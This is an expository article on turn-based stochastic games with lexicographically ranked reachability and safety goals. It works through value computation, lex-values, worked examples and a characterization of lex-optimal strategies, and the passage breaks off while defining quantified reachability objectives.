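# Turn-based stochastic games with ranked reachability and safety goals

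## Turn-based stochastic games with a single goal

A turn-based stochastic game is a mathematical model of two players competing through moves with partly random results. A token stands on one of finitely many states. Each state belongs to one player, who picks an action whenever the token is there. The action determines the probability of each possible next state. One player, Max, wants the token to reach certain states or to avoid them forever, and the other, Min, wants to prevent this. Computer scientists use such games to design and check systems that have to work in an environment nobody fully controls. Max represents the controller, Min represents whatever might work against it, and the random moves represent failures and noise whose frequencies the designer knows. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) lists smart energy management, autonomous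 urban driving and robot motion planning among the applications.

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and Anne Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992) set out the turn-based, single-target form that most later work on algorithms starts from. But a controller usually has more than one goal. A car, for example, should put avoiding collisions ahead of arriving. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives*, solve games in which Max ranks several goals in strict order of importance. They do this by solving a sequence of single-goal games, so nearly everything about ranked goals depends on the theory of one goal.

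### States, actions and strategies

A game has a finite set of states, each owned by Max or Min. Every state has a non-empty finite set of available actions, and each available action has a probability distribution over next states. We write δ(s, a, s′) for the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A *sink* is a state whose actions all lead back to it with probability 1. The goal is not part of the game, so we can consider several goals for the same game.

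Here is a game with four states. Max owns *home*, Min owns *away*, and the other two states, *goal* and *trap*, are sinks.

| State | Owner | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | Max | try | goal with probability 2/5, trap 1/5, home again 2/5 |
| home | Max | pass | away |
| away | Min | return | home |
| away | Min | push | goal with probability 3/4, trap 1/4 |

A *play* is an infinite sequence of states and actions that obeys these rules. A *strategy* is a rule that picks each action based on the history of play, possibly at random. It is *memoryless* if its choices depend only on the current state, and *deterministic* if it never randomizes. Max has two memoryless deterministic strategies here, "always try" and "always pass", but infinitely many others, such as passing ten times and then trying.

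Suppose Max commits to "always try". This removes the action *pass*, so only Min still has choices. A game in which only one player has choices is a *Markov decision process*. If Min now commits to "always return", the token moves by chance alone, and the process is a *Markov chain*. From home, the token reaches the goal at once with probability 2/5 and returns home with probability 2/5, so the chance x of ever reaching the goal from home satisfies x = 2/5 + (2/5)x, which gives x = 2/3.

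Strategies with memory work the same way, except that the states of the remaining process must include the history of play, so there are generally infinitely many states. The probability of any finite stretch of play is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and a standard construction extends these probabilities to events about infinite plays.

### Reaching and avoiding

For a set T of states, *Reach(T)* is the goal of visiting at least one state of T at some time, and *Safe(T)* is the goal of never visiting T. Some authors name the safe region in which play should remain; here T is always the set to avoid. Every play either visits T or does not, so for any pair of strategies

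P(Safe(T)) = 1 − P(Reach(T)).

Maximizing the probability of Safe(T) means minimizing the probability of Reach(T), which is Min's task when Max pursues Reach(T). One can therefore solve a safety game by swapping Max's and Min's states, solving the resulting reachability game, and subtracting the answer from 1. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same exchange of roles to justify defining optimal strategies only for Max.

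### The value of a state

How well can Max do? Min's reply matters, so a strategy of Max is only as good as the probability it achieves against the worst reply. The *value* of a state s is the best such guarantee:

v(s) = sup over Max's strategies σ of inf over Min's strategies τ of P(goal), with play starting in s under σ and τ.

(The supremum and infimum are the maximum and minimum, or the limits of ever better choices where no best one exists.) In the example each player has two memoryless deterministic strategies, which makes four Markov chains. Starting from home, they give these probabilities:

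| Max | Min | Reach({goal}) | Safe({trap}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always try | always return | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| always try | always push | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| always pass | always return | 0 | 1 |
| always pass | always push | 3/4 | 3/4 |

For Reach({goal}), if Max commits first, trying guarantees 2/3, while passing guarantees nothing because Min can return the token forever. If Min commits first, returning limits Max to 2/3, while pushing would allow Max 3/4. The result is 2/3 in either order. For Safe({trap}), Max should pass and Min should push, and the result is 3/4 in either order.

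A player never does worse by choosing a strategy second, so the value Max can guarantee by choosing first is at most the value Min can hold Max to by choosing first. *Determinacy* means that these two values are equal.

The four rows are enough because more complex strategies cannot beat these simple ones. In every game with a reachability goal, each player has a memoryless deterministic strategy that is optimal from all states at once, and the game is determined. Exchanging the players' roles gives the same result for safety. The theorem is usually attributed to Condon, though Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, credit her with "a weak form of" it and point to older related results by Shapley for discounted payoffs and by Liggett and Lippman for long-run averages.

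Condon used a simpler model, in which separate "average" vertices send the token to each neighbour with equal probability, and asked whether Max wins with probability above 1/2. This loses no generality, because Bertrand and colleagues show how to replace arbitrary rational probabilities with a network of fair coin tosses, though the resulting game is moderately larger. No polynomial-time algorithm for Condon's question was yet known when they wrote.

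### The one-step equations

Values in neighbouring states constrain one another. If T is the target of a reachability goal, the value satisfies

- v(s) = 1 if s is in T;
- v(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ δ(s, a, s′) v(s′) if Max owns s;
- v(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ δ(s, a, s′) v(s′) if Min owns s.

The sums run over all next states s′ and average over chance. For Safe(T) the only change is that v(s) = 0 on T.

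In the example the goal is worth 1 and the trap 0 for both Reach({goal}) and Safe({trap}), so the two goals lead to the very same pair of equations:

v(home) = max{ v(away), 2/5 + (2/5)·v(home) }

v(away) = min{ v(home), 3/4 }

Yet the value is 2/3 for reaching the goal and 3/4 for avoiding the trap, so the equations have more than one solution. In fact, any number from 2/3 to 3/4 solves them when assigned to both states.

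Assigning 0.7 to both home and away satisfies the equations. Home is worth 0.7 because Max can pass to away, and away is worth 0.7 because Min can return the token to home. The equations allow this circular reasoning because they relate each state only to the next one. But a token that goes round forever never reaches the goal, so the reasoning does not justify 0.7 for Reach({goal}), and the right solution is the least one, 2/3. Such a token also never falls into the trap, so Max wins Safe({trap}) if it goes round forever. The right solution there is the greatest one, 3/4, which is the lowest value Min can hold Max to by pushing.

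Kelmendi and colleagues give an example with a larger gap. It contains a loop of two states in which only Max has a choice. Both states have value 1/2, but the equations also allow 1 for both. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) traces these extra solutions to *end components*, regions where the token can stay forever if both players cooperate. If play reaches the goal or the trap with probability 1 whatever the players do, the solution is unique.

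The least solution is always the value of a reachability goal, which Bertrand and colleagues prove by counting moves. They treat the states of T as sinks, which doesn't change the value because only the first visit counts. Let v₀ be 1 on T and 0 elsewhere, and let vₖ₊₁ be the result of substituting vₖ into the right-hand sides of the equations. Then vₖ(s) is the highest probability of reaching T within k moves that Max can guarantee from s. Allowing more moves never lowers this probability, so the vₖ converge from below to a limit v\*, which also solves the equations. Any other solution with entries between 0 and 1 is at least v₀ and, because the right-hand sides preserve order, at least every vₖ. So v\* is the least solution.

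It remains to show that neither player can do better than v\*. Max can get arbitrarily close to v\* by choosing a large k and playing the best strategy for k moves. Min can pick an action with the smallest average of v\* in each of its states. Then, however Max plays, the expected v\* of the token's position never exceeds its initial value. Since v\* is 1 on T and never negative, the probability of having reached T after any number of moves is at most this expectation, and hence at most v\* of the starting state. The result for safety follows by exchanging the players' roles, because subtracting from 1 turns the least solution into the greatest.

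The proof also shows that Min has a memoryless deterministic optimal strategy, which can be any fixed choice of a locally best action in each state. Choosing locally best actions is not always enough for Max. When both values are 2/3, passing and trying are equally good according to the equations, since 2/5 + (2/5)·(2/3) = 2/3. But if Max always passes and Min always returns, the probability of reaching the goal is 0. Max's locally best actions must also make progress towards the target.

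Bertrand and colleagues restore progress by giving an arrival at move i the value λ^i instead of 1, for some λ slightly below 1. In the example, passing now wastes two moves whenever Min returns the token, so trying is strictly better. In the discounted game, the equations have a single solution, and locally best actions are optimal for both players. Max has only finitely many memoryless deterministic strategies, so one of them is optimal for a sequence of λ approaching 1. That strategy is also optimal without the discount.

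When Max pursues safety, Max may choose any locally best action. Min is now the player who wants to reach T, so Min must avoid cycling forever without reaching it.

### Computing the value

*Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* (2020) distinguishes three families of algorithms: value iteration, strategy iteration and quadratic programming. The first two recur throughout the work on ranked goals.

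*Value iteration* carries out the calculation in the proof. For Reach({goal}), it starts with 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and repeatedly applies the one-step equations to the numbers from the previous round. The results converge to the value from below, often without reaching it in finitely many rounds. For Safe({trap}), it starts with 0 at the trap and 1 elsewhere, and the results converge to the value from above.

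| Round | Reach({goal}): home | Reach({goal}): away | Safe({trap}): home | Safe({trap}): away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6496 | 0.624 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At home the distance to 2/3 shrinks by a factor of 0.4 in each round and never reaches zero. In other games convergence can be so slow that a small change between rounds does not imply a small error. The descending numbers settle at 3/4 after three rounds, so without further work they cannot serve as an upper estimate that converges to the reachability value. The exact values can be computed in principle, because they are fractions whose denominators have a computable bound. Bertrand and colleagues round up to the next such fraction after every round. Their procedure stops at the exact value, but the guaranteed bound on the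 number of rounds is exponential.

*Strategy iteration* improves a strategy instead of a list of numbers. It starts with a memoryless deterministic strategy for Max, computes Min's best reply in the Markov decision process this leaves, and records the resulting probabilities. Wherever another action would give Max a strictly higher average of these probabilities, the algorithm switches to it, then repeats the process with the new strategy. Each round of switches yields a strictly better strategy, and there are only finitely many strategies, so the algorithm terminates. When no switch is left, the recorded probabilities solve the one-step equations, so they are at or above the least solution, which is the value. Since no strategy can guarantee more than the value, they equal it.

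If Max starts with "always pass", Min's best reply is to return, and both states score 0. Trying would give 2/5, so Max switches. Under "always try", both states score 2/3 and passing is no better, so the search ends after one switch. For "always pass", the equations reduce to v(home) = v(away) and v(away) = min{v(home), 3/4}, which hold for any common value up to 3/4. Bertrand and colleagues compute the scores by linear programming, and first set to 0 the score of every state from which Max's current strategy cannot guarantee a positive chance of reaching the target. Without this step, their program would return 3/4 for both states. Trying would then seem worth only 0.7, and the algorithm would stop with "always pass", which guarantees Max only a score of 0.

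## What it means to rank the goals

With one goal, each pair of strategies produces one probability, which Max wants to be high. With several goals, each pair produces a list of probabilities, so Max needs a rule for comparing lists. Suppose one strategy keeps a car from crashing with probability 0.95 and brings it to its destination with probability 0.40, while another achieves 0.93 and 0.90. A designer who ranks avoiding crashes strictly above reaching the destination will choose the first strategy.

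### The lexicographic order

That choice follows the *lexicographic order*, which sorts lists of numbers like words in a dictionary. Of two different lists (x₁, …, xₙ) and (y₁, …, yₙ), the larger is the one with the larger entry at the first position where they differ, whatever comes later. Chatterjee and colleagues call this position the *tiebreaker*. For example, (0.95, 0.40) is larger than (0.93, 0.90), and (0.9501, 0) is larger than (0.95, 1).

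For any two different lists, one is larger, so a finite set of lists always has a largest and a smallest member. An infinite set may have neither. If all entries lie between 0 and 1, the set still has a supremum and an infimum in this order, but these can look unlike its members. For example, the set of lists (1/2, 1), (3/4, 1), (7/8, 1) and so on has supremum (1, 0), although every list in it ends in 1. An upper bound must have 1 as its first entry, and (1, 0) is the smallest list that does. With ranked goals, it matters a good deal whether some strategy attains the supremum or whether ever better strategies only approach it.

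### Ranked preferences before 2020

Economists studied ranked, or lexicographic, preferences long before they appeared in stochastic games. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, find the lexicographic order implicit in Georg Cantor's work and a mention of lexicographic utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory. One axiom of standard expected-utility theory, the Archimedean axiom, excludes such preferences. If someone prefers p to q and q to r, the axiom requires some lottery between p and r to be exactly as good as q.

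Let p be arriving safely, q stopping safely short of the destination, and r crashing. For someone who ranks safety strictly first, any lottery between p and r with a positive chance of r is worse than q, while p itself is better. So no such lottery is exactly as good as q, and no single utility function can describe this person's preferences. Blume and colleagues explain that if one drops the axiom and keeps the others, preferences over gambles with n possible consequences correspond to at most n − 1 expected utilities in lexicographic order. They take an example from John Chipman, in which an investor first minimizes the probability of ruin and then, among gambles with equal probability of ruin, maximizes expected wealth. For a broader treatment, they refer to Peter Fishburn's survey *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules* (1974).

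Ranked payoffs do not always work in games. Fishburn showed this in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* (1971), refuting R. M. Thrall's 1954 claim, repeated by others, that they are "perfectly satisfactory for game theory". His counterexamples are small zero-sum games in which both players choose at the same moment, possibly at random. In one, which amounts to matching coins, player 1 cares first about the probability that the coins match and second about the probability of having shown heads, while player 2 wants to keep both low.

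- If player 1 commits first to heads with probability a, player 2 can hold the chance of a match down to the smaller of a and 1 − a. The best choice is a = 1/2, which guarantees (1/2, 1/2).
- If player 2 commits first, anything but an even chance of heads lets player 1 match more than half the time. Against an even chance player 1 always shows heads and gets (1/2, 1).

The result depends on who commits first, whereas in these games with only one payoff it never does. In another of Fishburn's games, player 1 picks the top row with probability a, player 2 picks the left column with probability p, and the payoff is (ap, (1 − a)(1 − p)). Player 2 answers any positive a with p = 0, which gives (0, 1 − a). Player 1 therefore wants a as small as possible, but a = 0 allows player 2 to answer with p = 1, which gives (0, 0). The supremum of player 1's guarantees is (0, 1), but no strategy attains it.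 Fishburn concluded that game theory without the Archimedean axiom seemed "rather barren".

His examples require the players to choose simultaneously. When the players take turns and the goals are to reach or avoid sets of states, best strategies do exist and it does not matter who commits to a strategy first, as later sections show.

By 2020 computer scientists had ranked goals in models with either an opponent or chance, but not both. In games without chance, Roderick Bloem and colleagues ranked long-run average payoffs in 2009 to construct systems with performance guarantees. In 2018 Bruyère, Hautem and Raskin treated a wider class of orders for such games, which includes the lexicographic order. In Markov decision processes, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib ranked discounted sums of rewards in 2015, and Wray and Zilberstein extended this to controllers that observe the state only partly.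 Chatterjee and colleagues present their definition as a straightforward adaptation of that last work to games.

### The lex-value

A *ranked objective* is a list of goals (Ω₁, …, Ωₙ), the most important first, in which each Ωᵢ is either Reach(Tᵢ) or Safe(Tᵢ). Reachability and safety goals may alternate in any way. A strategy σ of Max, a strategy τ of Min and a starting state s together determine the vector

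P(Ω) = (P(Ω₁), …, P(Ωₙ)).

All its entries describe the same random play, so Max cannot choose one strategy for the first goal and an unrelated one for the second. The *lex-value* of s is

v(s) = sup over σ of inf over τ of P(Ω), with play starting in s under σ and τ,

where both the supremum and the infimum refer to the lexicographic order. We keep the letter v because with n = 1 this is the ordinary value. For larger n, v(s) is a vector with entries v₁(s), …, vₙ(s).

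In the inner part of the formula, Max's strategy is fixed and Min first makes P(Ω₁) as small as possible. Among the replies that do so, Min picks those that make P(Ω₂) smallest, and so on down the list. Max then chooses the strategy whose worst vector is largest. Therefore, v₁(s) equals the single-goal value of Ω₁, so adding less important goals never lowers Max's value for the most important one.

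Chatterjee and colleagues also say informally that Max should pick a strategy that is optimal for the first goal and, among all such strategies, one that is optimal for the second. This is correct if "optimal for the second" refers to the strategy's performance on Ω₂ against only those replies that are already the worst possible for Ω₁.

Actions have lex-values too. The lex-value of action a in state s is the average of the vectors that may follow it,

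v(s, a) = Σ δ(s, a, s′) v(s′),

taken entry by entry. An action is *lex-optimal* if its lex-value is the largest available in a state of Max, or the smallest available in a state of Min. Each state has at least one lex-optimal action because it has only finitely many actions.

A strategy σ of Max is *lex-optimal* if, from every state s, the infimum of P(Ω) over Min's replies equals v(s). A reply that attains this infimum is a *lex-optimal counter-strategy* against σ. It may depend on σ, because Max fixes σ before Min replies. A strategy is *locally lex-optimal* if it uses only lex-optimal actions. Such a strategy can still send the token round in circles forever, as can happen with a single goal.

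### An example with eight states

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a game on the states p, q, r, s, t, u, v and w. Max's first goal is Reach({s, t}) and the second is Safe({t, u}). Because t belongs to both sets, reaching it achieves the first goal but violates the second.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Min | concede | s |
| p | Min | continue | q |
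| q | nobody (one action) | | r |
| r | Max | return | q |
| r | Max | gamble | t with probability 1/2, u 1/2 |
| r | Max | hedge | t with probability 1/2, v 1/2 |
| v | nobody (one action) | | u with probability 1/2, w 1/2 |

The remaining states s, t, u and w are sinks, so their lex-values depend only on which sets they belong to:

- s is in {s, t} and not in {t, u}, which gives (1, 1);
- t is in both sets, which gives (1, 0);
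- u is only in the set to avoid, which gives (0, 0);
- w is in neither set, which gives (0, 1).

The token moves from v to u or w with equal probability, so the lex-value of v is ½·(0, 0) + ½·(0, 1) = (0, 1/2).

At r, Max can gamble, hedge or return. Gambling is worth ½·(1, 0) + ½·(0, 0) = (1/2, 0), and hedging is worth ½·(1, 0) + ½·(0, 1/2) = (1/2, 1/4). Returning only leads back to r through q, so a strategy that returns forever never visits a sink and yields (0, 1).

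Both ways of leaving the loop reach {s, t} with probability 1/2, and staying in it forever never reaches that goal. The best first entry is therefore 1/2, and Max attains it only by eventually leaving with probability 1. Among the strategies that do so, those that always hedge on leaving have the largest second entry, 1/4. The lex-value of r is therefore (1/2, 1/4).

Since q leads only to r, q has the same lex-value as r. At p, Min can concede, which gives (1, 1), or continue, which gives (1/2, 1/4). Min continues, so p also has lex-value (1/2, 1/4).

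Returning is still a lex-optimal action at r, because it leads to q, which has the same lex-value as r. Max can return any finite number of times and then hedge without losing anything, but a strategy that always returns gets (0, 1), which is smaller than (1/2, 1/4). That strategy is therefore locally lex-optimal but not lex-optimal. It is also optimal for the second goal alone, since it avoids {t, u} with certainty. The next section deals with this problem, which is the main difficulty in computing lex-values.

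The ranking makes a large difference in this game. If Max ranks Safe({t, u}) first and Reach({s, t}) second, Max stays in the loop at r forever, because any exit risks reaching t or u. The probability of safety is then 1 and the probability of reaching {s, t} is 0. Under the original ranking, Max reaches {s, t} with probability 1/2, but the probability of safety is only 1/4.

### What Max can count on

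A lex-optimal strategy guarantees that, whatever Min does, the vector of probabilities is at least v(s) in the lexicographic order. For two goals, this means that every reply of Min leads to one of two results:

- P(Ω₁) is greater than v₁(s), and P(Ω₂) can be anything;
- P(Ω₁) equals v₁(s), and P(Ω₂) is at least v₂(s).

Min therefore cannot push the probability of the first goal below the first entry of the lex-value. The second entry limits Min in the same way for the second goal, but only when the first goal's probability exactly equals the first entry.

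Suppose a car should first avoid a crash and then arrive, and everything depends on one choice by Min.

| Min's action | Crash | Arrival | Vector (no crash, arrival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | 0.90 | (0.90, 0.90) |
| b | 0.09 | 0 | (0.91, 0) |

After b, the car usually ends up stranded, neither crashed nor at its destination. Action a gives the lexicographically smaller vector because 0.90 is less than 0.91, so a is Min's lex-optimal action and the lex-value is (0.90, 0.90). If Min picks b instead, Max gets (0.91, 0), which is lexicographically better than the lex-value even though the car never arrives.

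Max could not have prevented this, because Max has no choices in this game. If arrival were the only goal, its value would be 0, far below the 0.90 in the lex-value. In the eight-state game, the single-goal value of Safe({t, u}) at r is 1, but the second entry of the lex-value is only 1/4, because Max accepts a lower probability of safety to do better on the first goal. The second entry is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what Max could guarantee if the second goal were the only one.

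The size of the gap between 0.09 and 0.10 hardly matters. If b crashed the car with probability 0.0999, the lex-value would still be (0.90, 0.90), even though an adversary could reduce the probability of arrival to 0 by accepting a crash probability only 0.0001 lower. If b crashed it with probability exactly 0.10, the two actions would tie on the first goal, Min would choose b, and the lex-value would drop to (0.90, 0). An arbitrarily small change in one estimated probability can therefore move the second entry from 0.90 to 0.

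### Which adversaries fit

The lex-value assumes an opponent who ranks the goals as Max does but wants the opposite outcomes. This opponent above all wants the car to crash and, other things being equal, wants it not to arrive. The lex-value is also safe to use for a saboteur who cares only about crashes. Against a lex-optimal strategy, such a saboteur holds the first entry to exactly v₁(s), and the second entry is then at least v₂(s), whether or not the saboteur cares about it.

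The description is wrong for an opponent who will trade one goal against the other. Suppose the opponent minimizes k·P(no crash) + P(arrival), where k is the weight on crashing. Action a then scores 0.90k + 0.90 and b scores 0.91k, so the opponent prefers a only if k is greater than 90. A thief who wants to stop a delivery and would rather not hurt anybody picks b.

Min often doesn't represent a real opponent. Chatterjee and colleagues mention that stochastic games also serve as robust versions of Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities are not known precisely. For example, a and b could be two hypotheses about the same stretch of road, and the true one need not be the lexicographically worse one. The designer can rely on a crash probability of at most 0.10, but if b is true, the car never arrives. The same holds when Min represents other drivers pursuing their own goals.

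### Computing a floor for every goal

For a particular strategy of Max, a designer can find out what each goal is really guaranteed. Fixing the strategy leaves a Markov decision process in which only Min has choices, and this process is finite if the strategy needs only finite memory. The floor for goal i under the strategy σ is then

fᵢ(s) = inf over τ of P(Ωᵢ), with play starting in s under σ and τ,

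which is the kind of single-goal problem that strategy iteration solves in every round. One solves it separately for each goal, each time letting Min forget about all the others.

Each floor holds against every reply by Min, so Max is guaranteed all of them together, with P(Ω₁) at least f₁(s), P(Ω₂) at least f₂(s), and so on. If σ is lex-optimal, f₁(s) equals v₁(s), and no other floor exceeds the corresponding entry of the lex-value, because a lex-optimal counter-strategy limits Max to those entries. In the crash example the floors are 0.90 and 0. In the eight-state game, if Max always hedges at r, Min's only decision is at p, where continuing leads to (1/2, 1/4) and conceding to (1, 1). Continuing is worse for Max on both goals, so the floors are 1/2 and 1/4, which are exactly the entries of the lex-value.

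Two strategies with nearly the same lexicographic guarantee can have very different floors. Suppose Max chooses between two roads at the start. The open road leads to the state where Min picks a or b. On the closed road Min has no influence, and the car crashes with probability 0.10 and arrives with probability 0.89. The open road has value (0.90, 0.90) and the closed road (0.90, 0.89), so the lex-optimal strategy takes the open road. Both roads have a floor of 0.90 for avoiding a crash, but the floor for arrival is 0 on the open road and 0.89 on the closed one. By taking the open road, Max gives up a guaranteed 0.89 probability of arrival for an extra 0.01 that it gets only if Min is determined to cause crashes.

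A designer might therefore prefer to look directly for a strategy with high floors on all goals. Checking one given strategy is easy, as above, but searching through all of them is much harder. Chatterjee and colleagues report that, for stochastic games with unranked goals, it was still open in 2023 whether any algorithm can always decide if a strategy with given floors exists, even when every goal is to reach a set of states. However, algorithms can approximate the achievable combinations of floors to any desired precision.

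## Solving the game when play stops at a target

Both target sets in the eight-state game, {s, t} and {t, u}, consist only of sinks. A list of goals is an *absorbing objective* if all its target sets consist only of sinks. Games with absorbing objectives are easier than ranked games in general, because the token stays in the first target state it enters. That state determines which goals are met, so Max never needs to remember which targets the token has visited. If the token never enters a target, the play fails every reachability goal and meets every safety goal.

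### Solving the goals one after another

The natural method is to solve the game for the most important goal alone, delete every action that is not optimal for it, solve the remaining game for the next most important goal, and so on. Deleting these actions makes sense because no gain on a less important goal can make up for a loss on a more important one. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deleting all actions that are not lex-optimal, for both players, leaves the lex-values unchanged.

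In the eight-state game, the first goal is Reach({s, t}). For this goal alone, s and t are worth 1, u, v and w are worth 0, and p, q and r are worth 1/2. Conceding at p leads to a state worth 1, so Min should not concede, and we delete this action. At r, gambling and hedging both reach t with probability 1/2, and returning leads to q, which is also worth 1/2, so we keep all three of Max's actions.

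The second goal is Safe({t, u}). In the remaining game, Max can achieve it with certainty by always returning, because the token then circles between q and r and never enters t or u. The natural method therefore gives (1/2, 1) for r, but no strategy achieves this vector. Circling forever gives (0, 1), and the true lex-value is (1/2, 1/4). The method combines the first entry of a strategy that leaves the loop with the second entry of one that stays in it.

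This failure cannot occur if play has a fixed length. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies the natural method to a one-player problem and computes a separate value for each number h of remaining steps. In our example, returning from r would be optimal for the first goal if h is at least 3, because the token gets back to r after two steps and Max can use the third to leave. With one or two steps left, returning would be worth 0, so the method would delete it. The paper's algorithm also keeps actions that are within a small tolerance ε of the best, so a strategy may lose up to ε per step and hε overall.

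Without a step limit, the problem arises even when there is no opponent. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) seeks a strategy that reaches a target with the highest possible probability and, among all such strategies, takes the fewest steps on average when it succeeds. It distinguishes strategies that attain the highest probability from strategies that use only optimal actions. "Always return" uses only optimal actions but does not attain the highest probability.

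### The final set

To repair the method, we have to specify when Max may stop pursuing the reachability goals and attend only to safety. Max may do this once the token has hit a reachability target, or once no reachability goal has a positive lex-value any more.

For each reachability goal Reach(Tₖ), let Zₖ be the set of states x with vₖ(x) = 0. If R is the set of positions at which the list has reachability goals, the *final set* is

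F = (the union of Tₖ over all k in R) ∪ (the intersection of Zₖ over all k in R).

If there are no reachability goals, F contains all states. The algorithm also uses the set F₍<i₎, defined by the same formula but with only the reachability goals ranked above goal i.

The formula takes the union of the targets because play ends as soon as it reaches any of them. It takes the intersection of the sets Zₖ because Max can still gain something as long as at least one reachability goal has a positive entry.

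In the eight-state game the only reachability goal is Reach({s, t}). Its entry is 0 at u, v and w, so

F = {s, t} ∪ {u, v, w} = {s, t, u, v, w}.

The token can still move from v to u or w, but it can no longer reach s or t. Only p, q and r lie outside the final set.

The sets Zₖ depend on the lex-value, whose k-th component can be 0 even if Max could achieve the k-th goal were it the only one. For example, suppose Max chooses between two sinks a and b, and the goals are Reach({a}) and Reach({b}), in this order. Max could reach b with certainty, but only by giving up a. The lex-value is therefore (1, 0), so the starting state belongs to Z₂.

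### A test for lex-optimal strategies

The central theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues characterizes lex-optimal strategies in games with absorbing objectives. It states that a memoryless deterministic strategy of Max is lex-optimal exactly when

- it uses only lex-optimal actions, and
- from every state and against every strategy of Min, the token reaches F almost surely, that is, with probability 1.

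In the eight-state game, Max has a choice only at r, which leaves three memoryless deterministic strategies to test. "Always return" uses only lex-optimal actions, but the token never reaches F from q or r. "Always gamble" reaches F, but gambling is worth (1/2, 0) and is not lex-optimal. "Always hedge" uses only lex-optimal actions and reaches F.

Strategies that use memory or randomness can also be lex-optimal. Max could return ten times and then hedge, or flip a coin at each visit to r to decide between returning and hedging. But Max can play lex-optimally without memory or randomness.

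#### Why the conditions are sufficient

Suppose Max commits to a strategy σ that meets both conditions. Min then faces a Markov decision process and has a memoryless deterministic best reply τ.

Min needs only a memoryless deterministic strategy, by an argument that holds for any single player with absorbing goals. The vectors x for which some strategy achieves at least x in every entry form a convex polyhedron. Its lexicographically largest point is a corner, because if it lay strictly between two other points of the polyhedron, one of them would be larger. For each corner, there is a memoryless deterministic strategy that achieves it. The argument applies to Min because Min wants to reach what Max wants to avoid, and to avoid what Max wants to reach.

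Together, σ and τ produce a finite Markov chain. We show by induction on the goals, in order, that the probabilities of meeting them in this chain equal the lex-value. Suppose this holds for the first n − 1 goals. The probability of meeting the nth goal cannot exceed vₙ, since no strategy of Max guarantees more than the lex-value and τ is a best reply. We must still show that it is at least vₙ.

In Max's states, σ uses lex-optimal actions, so vₙ equals its average over the next states. In Min's states, τ uses actions that are optimal for the first n − 1 goals. Among these actions, the lex-optimal ones give the smallest average of vₙ, which equals vₙ, so vₙ is at most its average under τ. Therefore, vₙ never exceeds its average over the next states outside the target Tₙ.

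If goal n is Safe(Tₙ), this is enough to show that vₙ is at most the probability of Safe(Tₙ). The safety probabilities are the greatest solution of the chain's one-step equations, and by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, numbers that never exceed their own one-step averages are at most that solution.

If goal n is Reach(Tₙ), we need the least solution, but the argument only compares vₙ with the greatest solution. These two solutions are equal if we also require the value to be 0 in every state from which the chain cannot reach Tₙ, so we must check that vₙ is 0 in those states.

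The second condition of the theorem ensures this. From a state that cannot reach Tₙ, the token still reaches F almost surely. It arrives at either a sink in another target or a member of Zₙ, and vₙ is 0 at both. The expected value of vₙ cannot fall along the way, because vₙ never exceeds its one-step average. Since this expected value ends at 0, vₙ must be 0 at the starting state.

#### When the conditions are necessary

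A lex-optimal strategy can use only lex-optimal actions, because Min could otherwise push the result below the lex-value. Showing that the strategy must also reach F is harder.

Suppose Min has a reply that keeps the token outside F forever with positive probability. A finite Markov chain almost surely enters a set of states that it never leaves and whose states it visits infinitely often, so one such set, B, must lie outside F. From B the token never reaches any target, so Max gets 0 for every reachability goal, although every state of B has a positive lex-value for at least one of them.

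If all reachability goals rank above all safety goals, this result is lexicographically smaller than the lex-value, so Max's strategy was not lex-optimal. This conclusion does not follow when a safety goal ranks above a reachability goal, because a token that stays in B forever also avoids every unsafe state, which can make the result better for Max. Chatterjee and colleagues nevertheless draw the conclusion for every ranking.

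A small game shows this. Min owns the state *bend* and has two actions there. *Wait* leaves the token at *bend*, and *go* moves it to the sink *arrived* or the sink *crashed*, each with probability 1/2. Max has no choices, and the goals are Safe({crashed}) and Reach({arrived}), in that order.

If Min goes, the result is (1/2, 1/2). If Min waits forever, it is (1, 0), which is larger, so Min goes and the lex-value is (1/2, 1/2). Max has only one strategy, so it is lex-optimal. But Min can keep the token out of the final set, {arrived, crashed}, by waiting, so this lex-optimal strategy fails the second condition.

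The two conditions are therefore sufficient for every ranking, but we can rely on them being necessary only if no safety goal ranks above a reachability goal.

#### Why such strategies exist

When the reachability goals rank first, the theorem also implies that a memoryless deterministic lex-optimal strategy exists. We delete all actions that are not lex-optimal and consider the single goal Reach(F) in the remaining game. If the value of this goal were below 1 at some state, there would be a state outside F from which Max could not reach F at all. But some reachability goal has a positive lex-value at that state, so Max can reach that goal's target, which is part of F, with positive probability. The value of Reach(F) is therefore 1 everywhere. A memoryless deterministic optimal strategy for Reach(F) meets both conditions of the theorem.

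Chatterjee and colleagues state this existence result for both players and all rankings. Their proof has the same gap when safety ranks above reachability, but the result still holds, and one can prove it by combining the goals into a single weighted payoff. Neither argument gives an algorithm, because we need to know the lex-values before we can delete the right actions.

### Turning safety into reachability

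The natural method fails at the second goal because circling forever counts as perfect safety. To prevent this, we can replace the safety goal with one that rewards Max only for reaching the final set, and gives a larger reward for reaching safer states in it.

A *quantified reachability objective* does this. It gives each state y of a target set Y a weight g(y) between 0 and 1. Max receives the weight of the first state of Y that the token visits, and receives 0 if it never visits Y. The value of the objective under two given strategies is the expected payment,

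P(Reach(g)) = Σ P(y is the first state of Y that the token visits) · g(y),

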